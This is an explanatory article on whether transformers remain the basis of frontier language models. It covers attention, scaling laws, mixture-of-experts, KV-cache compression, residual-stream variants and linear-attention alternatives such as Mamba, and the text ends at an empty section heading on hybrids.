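# Are transformers still the right basis for frontier AI models, and what else do labs change to improve them?

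## What is a transformer, and how is progress in AI models measured?

A transformer is a neural network that alternates attention layers, which move information between the pieces of a text, with feed-forward layers, which process each piece separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Almost every leading language model is now based on it.

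Language models have improved a great deal since 2017, but the transformer is only one possible reason. Since then, AI companies have also bought far more computing power, collected better training text, learned to keep months-long training runs from failing, used each chip more efficiently and added a further round of training by trial and error. When a new model beats an old one, any of these changes could be the cause. The cause matters for forecasting because progress that depends on a rare new design follows a different pattern from progress that a company can buy.

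### One token's path through the network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplication by large tables of numbers. These numbers, called parameters, start out random, and training adjusts them.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are usually fragments of words. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, explain this choice with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into single letters would produce a sequence of 36 items, which is wastefully long. Splitting it into whole words would produce only 7, but the vocabulary would have to be enormous and the model couldn't represent new words. Fragments such as "ing" and "pre" avoid both problems.

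The network looks up each token in a learned table to get a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. In the original transformer, the vector had 512 entries. The network also needs each token's position in the text, since otherwise it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The original design added a second vector, which encodes the position, to the first.

From here on, each token has a running vector that passes through every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. The stream is a shared channel through which later layers can read what earlier layers wrote, and it does no processing of its own.

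Attention is the only step at which tokens exchange information. In the sentence "Maria put the cello in its case because it was fragile", the layer multiplies the running vector of the second "it" by a learned matrix to get a *query*. It multiplies the vector of every token up to that point by two other matrices to get a *key* and a *value* for each. Then it scores each key against the query by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results (their dot product). A high score means that the earlier token matters to "it".

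Suppose the scores are 2 for "cello", 1 for "case" and 0 for "because", and ignore the other words. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then adds up the three value vectors in those proportions and writes the result, after one more multiplication, into the stream of "it". That stream now carries information about the cello. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

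$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Very large scores would push nearly all the weight onto one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that learning would then slow to a crawl.

A real layer runs several of these operations in parallel, each with its own matrices. These are called attention heads, and the original transformer had eight per layer. Language models also apply a mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity so that its weight becomes zero. Without the mask, a model could use the token it is being trained to predict.

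The feed-forward layer follows attention and processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero and shrinks it back. With the standard proportions, this layer holds about two thirds of the parameters, based on the counts in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

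The pair of layers then repeats, 96 times in OpenAI's GPT-3. After the last pair, a matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Elhage and colleagues show that without these layers, a transformer could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

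The 2017 model had two halves, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Most language models keep only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only". Because of the mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a "KV cache" instead of recomputing them.

Attention's weak point is the amount of computation it needs for long texts. A text of $n$ tokens has $n$ queries, and each is compared with up to $n$ keys, which gives $n^2$ scores. Each head therefore needs a million scores for 1,000 tokens and ten billion for 100,000. (The mask makes almost half of them unnecessary, but the growth is still quadratic.) The feed-forward layers do the same amount of computation per token regardless of the text's length.

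How much this matters depends on the model's size. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the length-dependent part of the computation equals the rest when the number of tokens in the text is about 12 times the number of values in each of the model's vectors. For a model with vectors of 8,192 numbers, that is roughly 98,000 tokens. At the 1,024 tokens that they mostly used, the length-dependent part would be about 1% of the rest, and they left it out of their estimates. It can't be ignored when a model works through a large codebase.

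### Why it displaced the LSTM

Before 2017, the standard tool for text was the recurrent network, and its most successful form was the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of everything so far, called its hidden state. The new state $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ depends on the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and the current token $x_t$.

That formula makes training slow. The network cannot compute state 1,000 before state 999, so a chip built to do thousands of multiplications at once spends much of its time waiting. A transformer has no such chain within a layer. During training the whole text is already there, so the chip can process every position together, and each position supplies its own prediction to learn from. (Writing new text still goes token by token in both designs.)

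Recurrence also makes it hard to learn from distant words. Training sends a correction signal, the gradient, backwards from each error to the parameters that caused it. In a recurrent network, the signal from an error at token 100 passes through about 100 steps to reach token 1, and each step multiplies it. If each step scales the signal by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it is left, while at 1.1 it grows almost 14,000-fold. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) proves that the signal shrinks exponentially whenever the network's recurrent weights are small enough. The tutorial *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) describes this shrinkage, known as vanishing, as more common than runaway growth.

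The LSTM has gates that let some memory pass from step to step almost unchanged, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Attention avoids the problem by connecting any two tokens in one operation, however far apart they are, so the gradient has a short path back.

Experiments support this. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text and found that the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage just as well, but did worse on later tokens, where there was more context to use. On English-to-German translation, Vaswani and colleagues' larger transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Several of Google's recurrent systems combined had scored 26.3, using about eight times as much computation for training.

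### The stages of training

Training a modern model starts with *pretraining*, in which the model predicts the next token at each position in a very large corpus. An algorithm called an optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. This stage produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

*Mid-training* is a newer and less precisely defined term. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a smaller, more carefully selected mix of data, often with a lot of code, mathematics or long documents.

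*Post-training* makes the base model usable. It normally starts with fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training used to be a short finishing step, but Microsoft AI (2026) reports that reinforcement learning kept raising the scores of its model MAI-Thinking-1 over many thousands of steps.

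*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it. This is a useful first approximation, but it fits long reinforcement learning runs less well. Whether those runs add new ability or mostly bring out what is already there is part of the dispute over what deserves credit for progress.

### Loss and perplexity

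Pretraining has a natural score, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to "really" after "I", 0.5 to "like" after "I really", and 0.2 to "chocolate" after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is their average, about 1.54. It is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

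Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, here about 4.6. Loosely, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely words each time. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, the loss would fall to 1.30 and the perplexity to 3.7. The loss can never reach zero on real text, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.

Loss per token can't be compared directly between models that split text into different tokens, because they predict different units of text. Loss also depends on the test text, since source code is far more predictable than chat.

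*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that loss tracks the core of AI progress and that developers should use it as a shared measure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees most other methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge corpus. But people use models to do tasks, so the other way to measure progress is to set tasks and count successes. The research group Epoch AI combines many such benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

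The two measures do not always improve together. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) compared reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models whose base models had the same perplexity, the index still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). So a good deal of recent improvement does not show up in pretraining loss, at least among open models.

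### Scaling laws and the cost of training

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of size, with ample data, cut it by the same percentage, about 5%. When a compute budget $C$ was divided well between model size and training, the loss fell as $C^{-0.05}$, so ten times the compute reduced it by about 11%. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered within wide limits.

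Such a fitted formula is a scaling law. A later version, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), treats model size and data separately:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data.

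To use either law one has to count compute. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes $2N$ FLOP. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, costs about twice as much again. That comes to $6N$ per token, and over the whole run

$$C \approx 6ND$$

In a mixture of experts (a design in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward blocks), $N$ must be the number of *active* parameters, because only the parameters used for a token add to its computation. For example, training a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens takes about $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give a figure twenty times too high.

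The two laws differ on how to divide compute between model size and training data. Under the 2020 law, ten times the compute should go towards a model about five times larger, trained on only about twice the data. Under the 2022 law, both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2, which led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Its creators tested the 2022 law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, using the same compute budget. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

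The reason the first law was wrong is still not fully settled. The survey attributes the error to extrapolation from the early part of training runs. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a difference in parameter counts, which excluded the token table in the 2020 work and included it in the 2022 work. Under either explanation, careful researchers fitted a curve that matched small models well but was a poor guide for large ones. Much of the evidence about AI progress relies on similar extrapolation.

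### Compute-equivalent gain

Under the 2020 law, if a change lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.90, achieving the same 5% reduction without that change would take about 2.8 times the compute. Researchers convert improvements into compute because small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute.

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a change cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old recipe needs $10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a given loss and a new recipe needs $2.5\times10^{23}$, the gain is 4. A lab that uses the full $10^{24}$ FLOP on the new recipe gets the performance that the old recipe would have reached with $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Epoch AI calls the larger figure the lab's "effective compute".

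The measure also works for changes made after pretraining, if benchmark scores replace loss. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed improved scores on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The same technique can produce a large gain on one benchmark and none on another. Browsing, for example, helps a model look things up but does little for algebra.

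The gain from a new recipe can also vary with the compute budget, which a single number doesn't show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function $f(C)$, such that the new recipe with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old recipe with compute $C$. If $f$ is the same at every budget, a university and a large company get the same gain, but if $f$ grows with $C$, the gain is scale-dependent and a small experiment will understate the gain at larger budgets.

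### Five sources of progress, and why they are hard to separate

Labs' changes fall roughly into five groups. *Architecture* is the layout of the network's computations. *Data* covers which text the model learns from and in what proportions. *Run stability* means keeping a long training run going without sudden jumps in the loss or week-long delays from broken chips. *Hardware use* is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into the model's own computations. *Reinforcement learning* covers the method itself and the tasks and scoring programs it needs.

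Not all of these show up as a compute-equivalent gain. If engineers raise a chip's useful output from 30% to 45% of its peak rate, the lab gets 50% more FLOP from the same chips in the same time. The extra compute makes the model better, but the recipe is no more efficient per FLOP, so the gain is 1. Improving stability has partly the same effect, because crashes waste chip time. But a more stable recipe may also tolerate larger updates at each step, in which case the model learns more per FLOP.

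The groups also depend on one another. For attention, Vaswani and colleagues chose the dot product over an older way of scoring tokens that needed about as much computation in theory, because chips already had very fast code for multiplying matrices. The transformer's ability to train on all positions at once is of little use on a machine that does one thing at a time. It beat the LSTM on graphics chips specifically, and a new layer today may look good or bad depending on which chip runs it.

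Data and training method are just as hard to separate. A set of ten thousand hard mathematics problems with final answers but no worked solutions is almost useless for next-token prediction, because it contains so little text to learn from. The same set is valuable for reinforcement learning, which can use the final answers to check a model's attempts. But reinforcement learning also needs a base model that solves some of the problems some of the time, because otherwise there is no success to reinforce, and that ability comes from pretraining. Chinchilla doesn't fit cleanly into any of the five groups, because its advantage came from dividing the same compute budget differently between model size and data.

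When changes interact like this, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose a new layer alone gives a 1.2x gain, new data alone gives 1.2x, and both together give 3x. The layer is credited with 1.2x if it is added first, but with 2.5x if it is added after the data. Changes can also give a smaller gain together than their separate gains predict. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of historical improvements one at a time, and multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7x, but the actual gain from all of them together was 7.9x.

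Outsiders also have difficulty measuring progress because they mostly see finished models in which everything changed at once. Epoch AI notes that a model's training compute is often unknown, and that there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend. Small experiments that change one thing at a time avoid this problem, but the gains they measure can change with scale. In Epoch AI's reading of experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3 at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 at $3\times10^{16}$. Both budgets are many millions of times smaller than those labs use today.

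## How much of the 2017 design is left in the models of 2026?

The large models of late 2026 keep the overall layout of the 2017 transformer, but developers have changed almost every part. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters and usually a technical report. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* collects their specifications.

| Part | 2017 transformer | Large open-weight models, late 2026 |
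|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | One stream, to which each layer adds its output | Still there; some models run four streams in parallel or weight the earlier outputs |
| Attention | In every layer, over the whole text | In at least some layers, often over selected tokens only |
| Keys and values | Separate for each head | Shared between heads, or stored in compressed form |
| Feed-forward layers | One block per layer, which every token uses | Still there, but split into many blocks, of which each token uses a few |
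| Training target | Next token of a translation | Next token of general text, then reinforcement learning |
| Halves | Encoder and decoder | Nearly always a decoder only |
| Position | A vector added at the start | Usually a rotation of the queries and keys; sometimes nothing |
| Normalisation (rescaling vectors to a standard size) | After each layer | Usually before each layer |

Models differ a lot in how far they have moved from the 2017 design. IBM's Granite 4.1 is among the closest to it, and an engineer who knew only the 2017 paper would recognise most of it. It has 30 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and has 64 layers that each attend to the whole text.

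Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. Mistral counts 49 billion of them as active for each token, while Raschka lists 52 billion. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that both are right, because the higher figure includes the embedding and output layers.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is much further from the 2017 design. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Only 24 of its 93 layers use attention, and the other 69 use a substitute that takes less computation and compresses earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. It also has no position signal in any layer, and Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, knows of no earlier frontier-level model built that way.

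### Mixture of experts

In the 2017 design, every token uses every feed-forward parameter, so a model with twice as many needs about twice as much computation to run. A mixture of experts (MoE) lets a model have more parameters without a proportional increase in computation. It replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small learned component called a router sends each token to a few of them.

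A layer might have four experts and use two for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, say 2, 1, 0 and −1. The software keeps the top two scores and applies softmax to them, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The first two experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together using those weights. The layer skips the other two experts for this token but may use them for the next.

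Kimi K3 has 896 routed experts per layer and uses 16 of them for each token. According to its model card, the model first shrinks the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, so that each expert is smaller. Two additional "shared" experts process every token. Each routed expert has about 33 million parameters, and over 92 layers the routed experts total about 2.7 trillion, nearly all of the model's parameters.

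An MoE saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need any of its parameters, and Kimi (2026) recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked chips. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the remaining experts learn little, and the chips that hold the busy ones delay all the others. To prevent this, Kimi sets each expert's share of tokens from the distribution of the router's scores.

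MoE is the most widely adopted change in large models. Every 2026 model in Raschka's gallery with more than 33 billion parameters is an MoE. Those above 500 billion use about 3% to 10% of their parameters for each token.

### Shrinking the KV cache

Each time a model generates a token, its attention layers read the keys and values of all the earlier tokens from a store called the KV cache. Chips can multiply numbers much faster than they can fetch them from memory, so in a long text the fetching limits the speed. A smaller KV cache makes the model faster and lets one chip serve more users.

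In grouped-query attention, several query heads share keys and values. Granite 4.1 has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads use each set. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, so a layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number and 64 layers, the model needs 256 KiB per token, or 32 GiB for the longest text it accepts (131,072 tokens). If every query head had its own keys and values, the longest text would need 128 GiB.

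Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek developed, compresses each token's vector into a short "latent" vector in each layer and stores only that, instead of sharing keys and values between heads. Each head has its own matrices for turning the latent vector back into keys and values, so the heads can still attend to different things. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, needs 68.6 KiB per token across 61 layers, or 576 numbers per layer, just over a quarter of Granite's figure. K3 needs 27 KiB because only 24 of its layers have a cache that grows with the text.

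### Changing the residual stream

For years developers left the residual stream alone. Two recent changes alter how layers read from it and add to it.

The first, hyper-connections, gives each token several parallel streams, typically four. Making the whole network four times wider would be very expensive, so each layer still works on a vector of the ordinary size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the update rule for each layer. With the layer numbers left out, it is

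$$X_{\text{new}} = BX + C\,F(AX)$$

where $X$ holds the streams, one per row, and $F$ is the attention or feed-forward layer. $A$ blends the streams into one input vector, $C$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $B$ mixes the streams with one another. With a single stream and all three set to 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary residual stream.

*cmHC* (2026) attributes the unstable training of the original hyper-connections to the unconstrained matrix $B$. Each layer has its own $B$, and a signal from the first layer passes through all the later layers, so the effects multiply. If each $B$ enlarges the signal by 5%, 120 of them enlarge it about 350-fold.

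DeepSeek's fix is called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. It forces each $B$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. With two streams, such a matrix might be

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

If the streams hold the values 10 and 2, they become 8.4 and 3.6. Their total is still 12, and the larger value has not grown. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this holds at any depth. To get such a matrix, *mHC* (2025) takes the exponential of each learned entry to make it positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn until they all sum to about 1. DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3-Flash use mHC with four streams, and Tencent's Hy4 uses a variant.

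The second change, the Kimi team's attention residuals, addresses a different problem, which the team calls dilution. A plain stream adds every layer's output with the same weight, so the total grows with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks. A useful result from layer 5 may be a small part of what layer 90 receives. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this effect.

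Attention residuals let each layer choose how much of each earlier output it receives. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer $l$ is

$$a_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the token's initial vector and the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax, as in ordinary attention, and add up to 1. Each layer has a learned query, and it scores the earlier outputs against that query. So this is attention over the layers of the network, for one token at a time, where ordinary attention works over the tokens of a text.

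Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so the usual version groups the layers into blocks and keeps only the sum of each block's outputs. K3 has eight blocks, so a layer can draw on about nine vectors at most. According to Raschka, K3's attention residuals add about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of running the model.

### N-gram memory tables

An ordinary transformer looks up a vector for each token separately, then uses its layers to combine tokens that belong together, such as the fragments of a person's name. Some 2026 models also have a table of vectors for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. They look up the last few tokens as a unit and add the resulting vector to the network's computation. The lookup takes almost no arithmetic, however large the table is.

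The table can't have a row for every n-gram. An experimental model from Alibaba's Qwen team has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, which allows about 62 billion pairs, but its table has only about 320 million rows. A fixed formula, called a hash, assigns each n-gram to a row, so unrelated n-grams sometimes share one. The model uses 16 separate hashes, so two n-grams are unlikely to share a row under all of them.

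These tables can be very large. The Qwen model's table has 51 billion parameters, compared with 125 billion in the main network. Meituan's 1.6-trillion-parameter model of November 2026 has about 135 billion parameters in its tables. Like MoE, the tables let a model store more information without much more computation per token, but the choice of row depends only on the recent tokens, not on what the layers have computed.

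### Lower loss, or room to grow?

Architecture research can be seen as mainly removing obstacles to further scaling, rather than collecting small changes that each lower the loss a little. Loss falls smoothly with scale only while nothing else limits the model. A recurrent network with ten times the compute still has trouble learning from distant words, so much of the extra compute is wasted. Attention removed that obstacle for long texts, and the residual stream removed a similar one for deep networks. Each change let models grow until they reached the next limit.

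Grouped-query attention fits this view well. Labs use it because the key-value cache would otherwise take up too much memory. Sharing keys and values restricts what the heads can do, so nobody would adopt it to lower the loss of a model of fixed size. Normalising queries and keys also fits, since it does little for small models but helps keep large training runs stable.

MoE fits too, although its benefit can look like ordinary loss reduction. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on Moonshot's earlier model, reports that adding experts at fixed compute consistently lowered the loss. The extra experts made the model larger, and MoE allows this without more computation per token. The obstacle it removes is the link between a model's size and the computation it needs.

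Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token. K3 has 2.7 times as many in total and 3.3 times as many active, so computation per token grew faster than total size. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) made a model of this size practical, but it can't explain all of K3's improvement, because Moonshot also used more computation.

The original residual stream clearly removed an obstacle. If each layer replaced its input instead of adding to it, signals would pass through a long chain of multiplications and shrink or explode, much as they do in a recurrent network. The case for the newer versions is weaker, because mHC removes an obstacle to stable training that hyper-connections had created.

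*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that adding attention residuals to models of 5 to 15 billion parameters cut the loss by about 0.017 and raised scores on several benchmarks by 3 to 5 points. If the loss was around 2.0 to begin with, the 2020 scaling law implies that the same cut would otherwise take about 19% more compute. That compares well with the training overhead of about 4%, but it looks like the kind of small gain that the obstacle view treats as secondary. If dilution limits depth, the gain should increase as models get deeper, but a single figure for the whole range of sizes can't show whether it does.

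The obstacle view is also hard to prove wrong. Its defenders can say that an obstacle starts as a slight inefficiency and gets worse with scale, so almost any small gain could be an early sign of one. The view is most convincing when a change does nothing for small models and a lot for large ones. So far, it explains grouped-query attention and MoE better than it explains the new residual streams.

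### What counts as "still a transformer"?

Whether transformers are still the right basis for frontier models depends partly on what the word means. A strict definition could require three things:

- every layer attends to the whole text so far;
- every token passes through the same feed-forward blocks;
- each layer adds its output to a single residual stream.

The strict definition allows changes in size, position signals and normalisation, as well as grouped-query attention. Granite 4.1 still qualifies. Mistral Large 4 fails the first two conditions, because its attention layers read only selected tokens and it is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Kimi K3 fails all three. Under this definition, developers of the largest open models have already stopped building transformers, after changing the design one part at a time.

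In the usual, loose sense of the word, a transformer is a model with attention in some layers, feed-forward layers, and a residual pathway that connects them. A model built only from fixed-state layers would not qualify. Under this definition, the transformer has no successor yet. Every 2026 model in Raschka's gallery meets it, and even the hybrids with the least attention use it in about one of every eight layers that move information between tokens.

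So "the transformer has been replaced" and "nothing has replaced the transformer" can both be true of a model such as K3, because the first refers to how much Moonshot changed and the second to what it kept.

None of this settles how the strongest models are built, because their developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly do not disclose their designs. When Kimi released K3, it ranked the model behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *When Architecture Becomes Infrastructure* (Yin, 2026) notes that many people assume the closed models have fairly conventional architectures. The models' prices and response times are consistent with this assumption, but a closed lab could be using a layer that no open model has, and outsiders might not know.

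## Why has nothing replaced attention altogether?

Researchers have built many substitutes for attention that need less computation, and such substitutes make up 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers. But the large open models of 2026 all keep some attention layers. The substitutes save memory by compressing the earlier text, which loses details that a model may need later.

### Linear attention, Mamba and the delta rule

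Ordinary attention has to keep every earlier key, because softmax uses the score of each one against the new query. Without softmax, the output for a query $q$ would be the sum of $v_i(k_i^{T}q)$ over the earlier tokens, which equals $\left(\sum_i v_i k_i^{T}\right)q$. The part in brackets does not depend on the query, so a layer can build it up as the text comes in and discard the individual keys and values. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) introduced this method in *Transformers are RNNs*. It is called linear attention because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

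For each token, the layer updates a table $S$, called its state, and then reads from it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{T}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Suppose each key has two numbers and each value is a single number. The layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under the key (0, 1), so the state is (5, 3). The query (1, 0) returns 5 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 5, which is correct. If the text later changes the first value to 2, the layer adds 2 under the same key. The state becomes (7, 3), and the same query returns 7 instead of 2.

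The delta rule fixes this. The layer first reads what the state already returns for the new key, then adds only the difference:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{T}$$

The number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the difference to correct. The difference here is 2 − 5 = −3, so with $\beta_t = 1$ the state becomes (2, 3) and the query returns 2.

Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, comes from state-space models, a tool from control engineering. Its main feature is that the layer shrinks its old state at each token before adding to it. The layer computes the amount of shrinking from the token itself, so it can keep a name and gradually forget filler words. In the later Mamba-2, each head shrinks its state by a single factor $a_t$, and the update is linear attention with decay: $S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{T}$.

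Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba's Qwen models use, combines decay with the delta rule:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{T}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{T}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Kimi Delta Attention, the substitute in K3, replaces the single decay factor $\alpha_t$ with a separate one for each entry of the key. One head can then forget some kinds of information quickly and keep others for a long time.

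All of these layers are recurrent networks, like the LSTM, but they train faster. Each update only multiplies the old state and adds to it, so a chip can merge many updates into one and process long stretches of text in parallel. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (Beren, 2026) describes this as the trick that made recurrence practical again.

### What a fixed state saves and loses

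The linear layers described in *KV cache & hybrid attention* keep a fixed state of 16 tables of 128 by 128 numbers, which takes up 512 KiB at two bytes per number. An attention layer that stores eight keys and eight values for each token, each 128 numbers long, needs 4 KiB per token, so its cache reaches 512 KiB after 128 tokens. After a million tokens, the cache is about 8,000 times larger than the fixed state.

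The saving comes with a limit on how many facts each table can hold without interference. In the small example above, each key has two numbers, so at most two keys can avoid interfering with each other. If the layer now stores 8 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), the delta rule stores the new fact exactly, but the query (1, 0) returns 4.64 instead of 2. With keys of 128 numbers, the same interference starts at the 129th key in each table.

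A better update rule can delay the problem but can't remove it, because a state of fixed size holds a fixed number of bits. The 512 KiB state holds about 4.2 million bits, and a random token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries 17.6 bits, so the state could hold at most about 240,000 random tokens. Beren notes that a fixed state could match a growing one only if the extra text were redundant. Real text is partly redundant, which is why these layers work as well as they do.

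A linear layer also has to discard some of the earlier text before the model reads the question, so it can lose details that the question depends on. Attention keeps all of the earlier text, so the model can select the relevant parts after reading the question.

### Recall and copying experiments

In experiments, failures appear long before the theoretical storage limit. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers and Mamba models to copy random strings. The transformers learned from far fewer examples. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, transformers with a suitable position signal could also copy much longer strings, while Mamba failed on strings only slightly longer than those it was trained on.

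The same team then tested language models pretrained on the same corpus. Each model read a phone book and had to give one person's number. Once the book had about 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

Recall matters in ordinary text as well as in artificial tests like the phone book. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, an older attention-free design. Most of the gap in perplexity between the two kinds of model (82%) came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling a phrase from earlier in the passage, such as the second half of an unusual name.

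The largest of these comparisons, Nvidia's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), used models of 8 billion parameters trained on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but fell behind on copying and on learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average.

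### A limit on every subquadratic model

These experiments test particular designs, and another might do better. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) proves a limit on all designs whose computation grows more slowly than $n^2$, including Mamba and linear attention.

The task is to find the most similar or least similar pair among $n$ short documents, judged by the words they contain. Comparing every pair takes about $n^2$ steps. The proof shows that a much faster method, such as one taking $n^{1.9}$ steps, would also give a faster way to solve satisfiability, a famous hard problem. Satisfiability asks whether some assignment of true and false to $m$ variables meets a list of conditions.

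The least-similar case shows how the link works. We split the variables into two halves and list all $2^{m/2}$ assignments of each half. We then turn each assignment into a "document" whose words are the conditions it fails to meet. If a document from the first list shares no words with one from the second, at least one of the two assignments meets each condition, so together they solve the problem. With $n = 2^{m/2}$ documents per list, comparing all pairs takes about $2^m$ steps, the same as trying every assignment. A method that took $n^{1.9}$ steps would need only $2^{0.95m}$ steps.

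The strong exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture that no such shortcut exists for satisfiability in general. If it is true, no subquadratic model can solve the document task, however well it is trained. Alman and Yu also show that a small transformer can solve the task.

The theorem matters less in practice than it might seem to, because it concerns the hardest possible inputs. Real documents aren't built to be difficult, so a search engine can often find near-duplicates quickly. The theorem also doesn't apply to hybrids, since even one full-attention layer makes a model's computation grow quadratically with input length. The recall experiments are better evidence about everyday use.

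### Hybrids and their ratios

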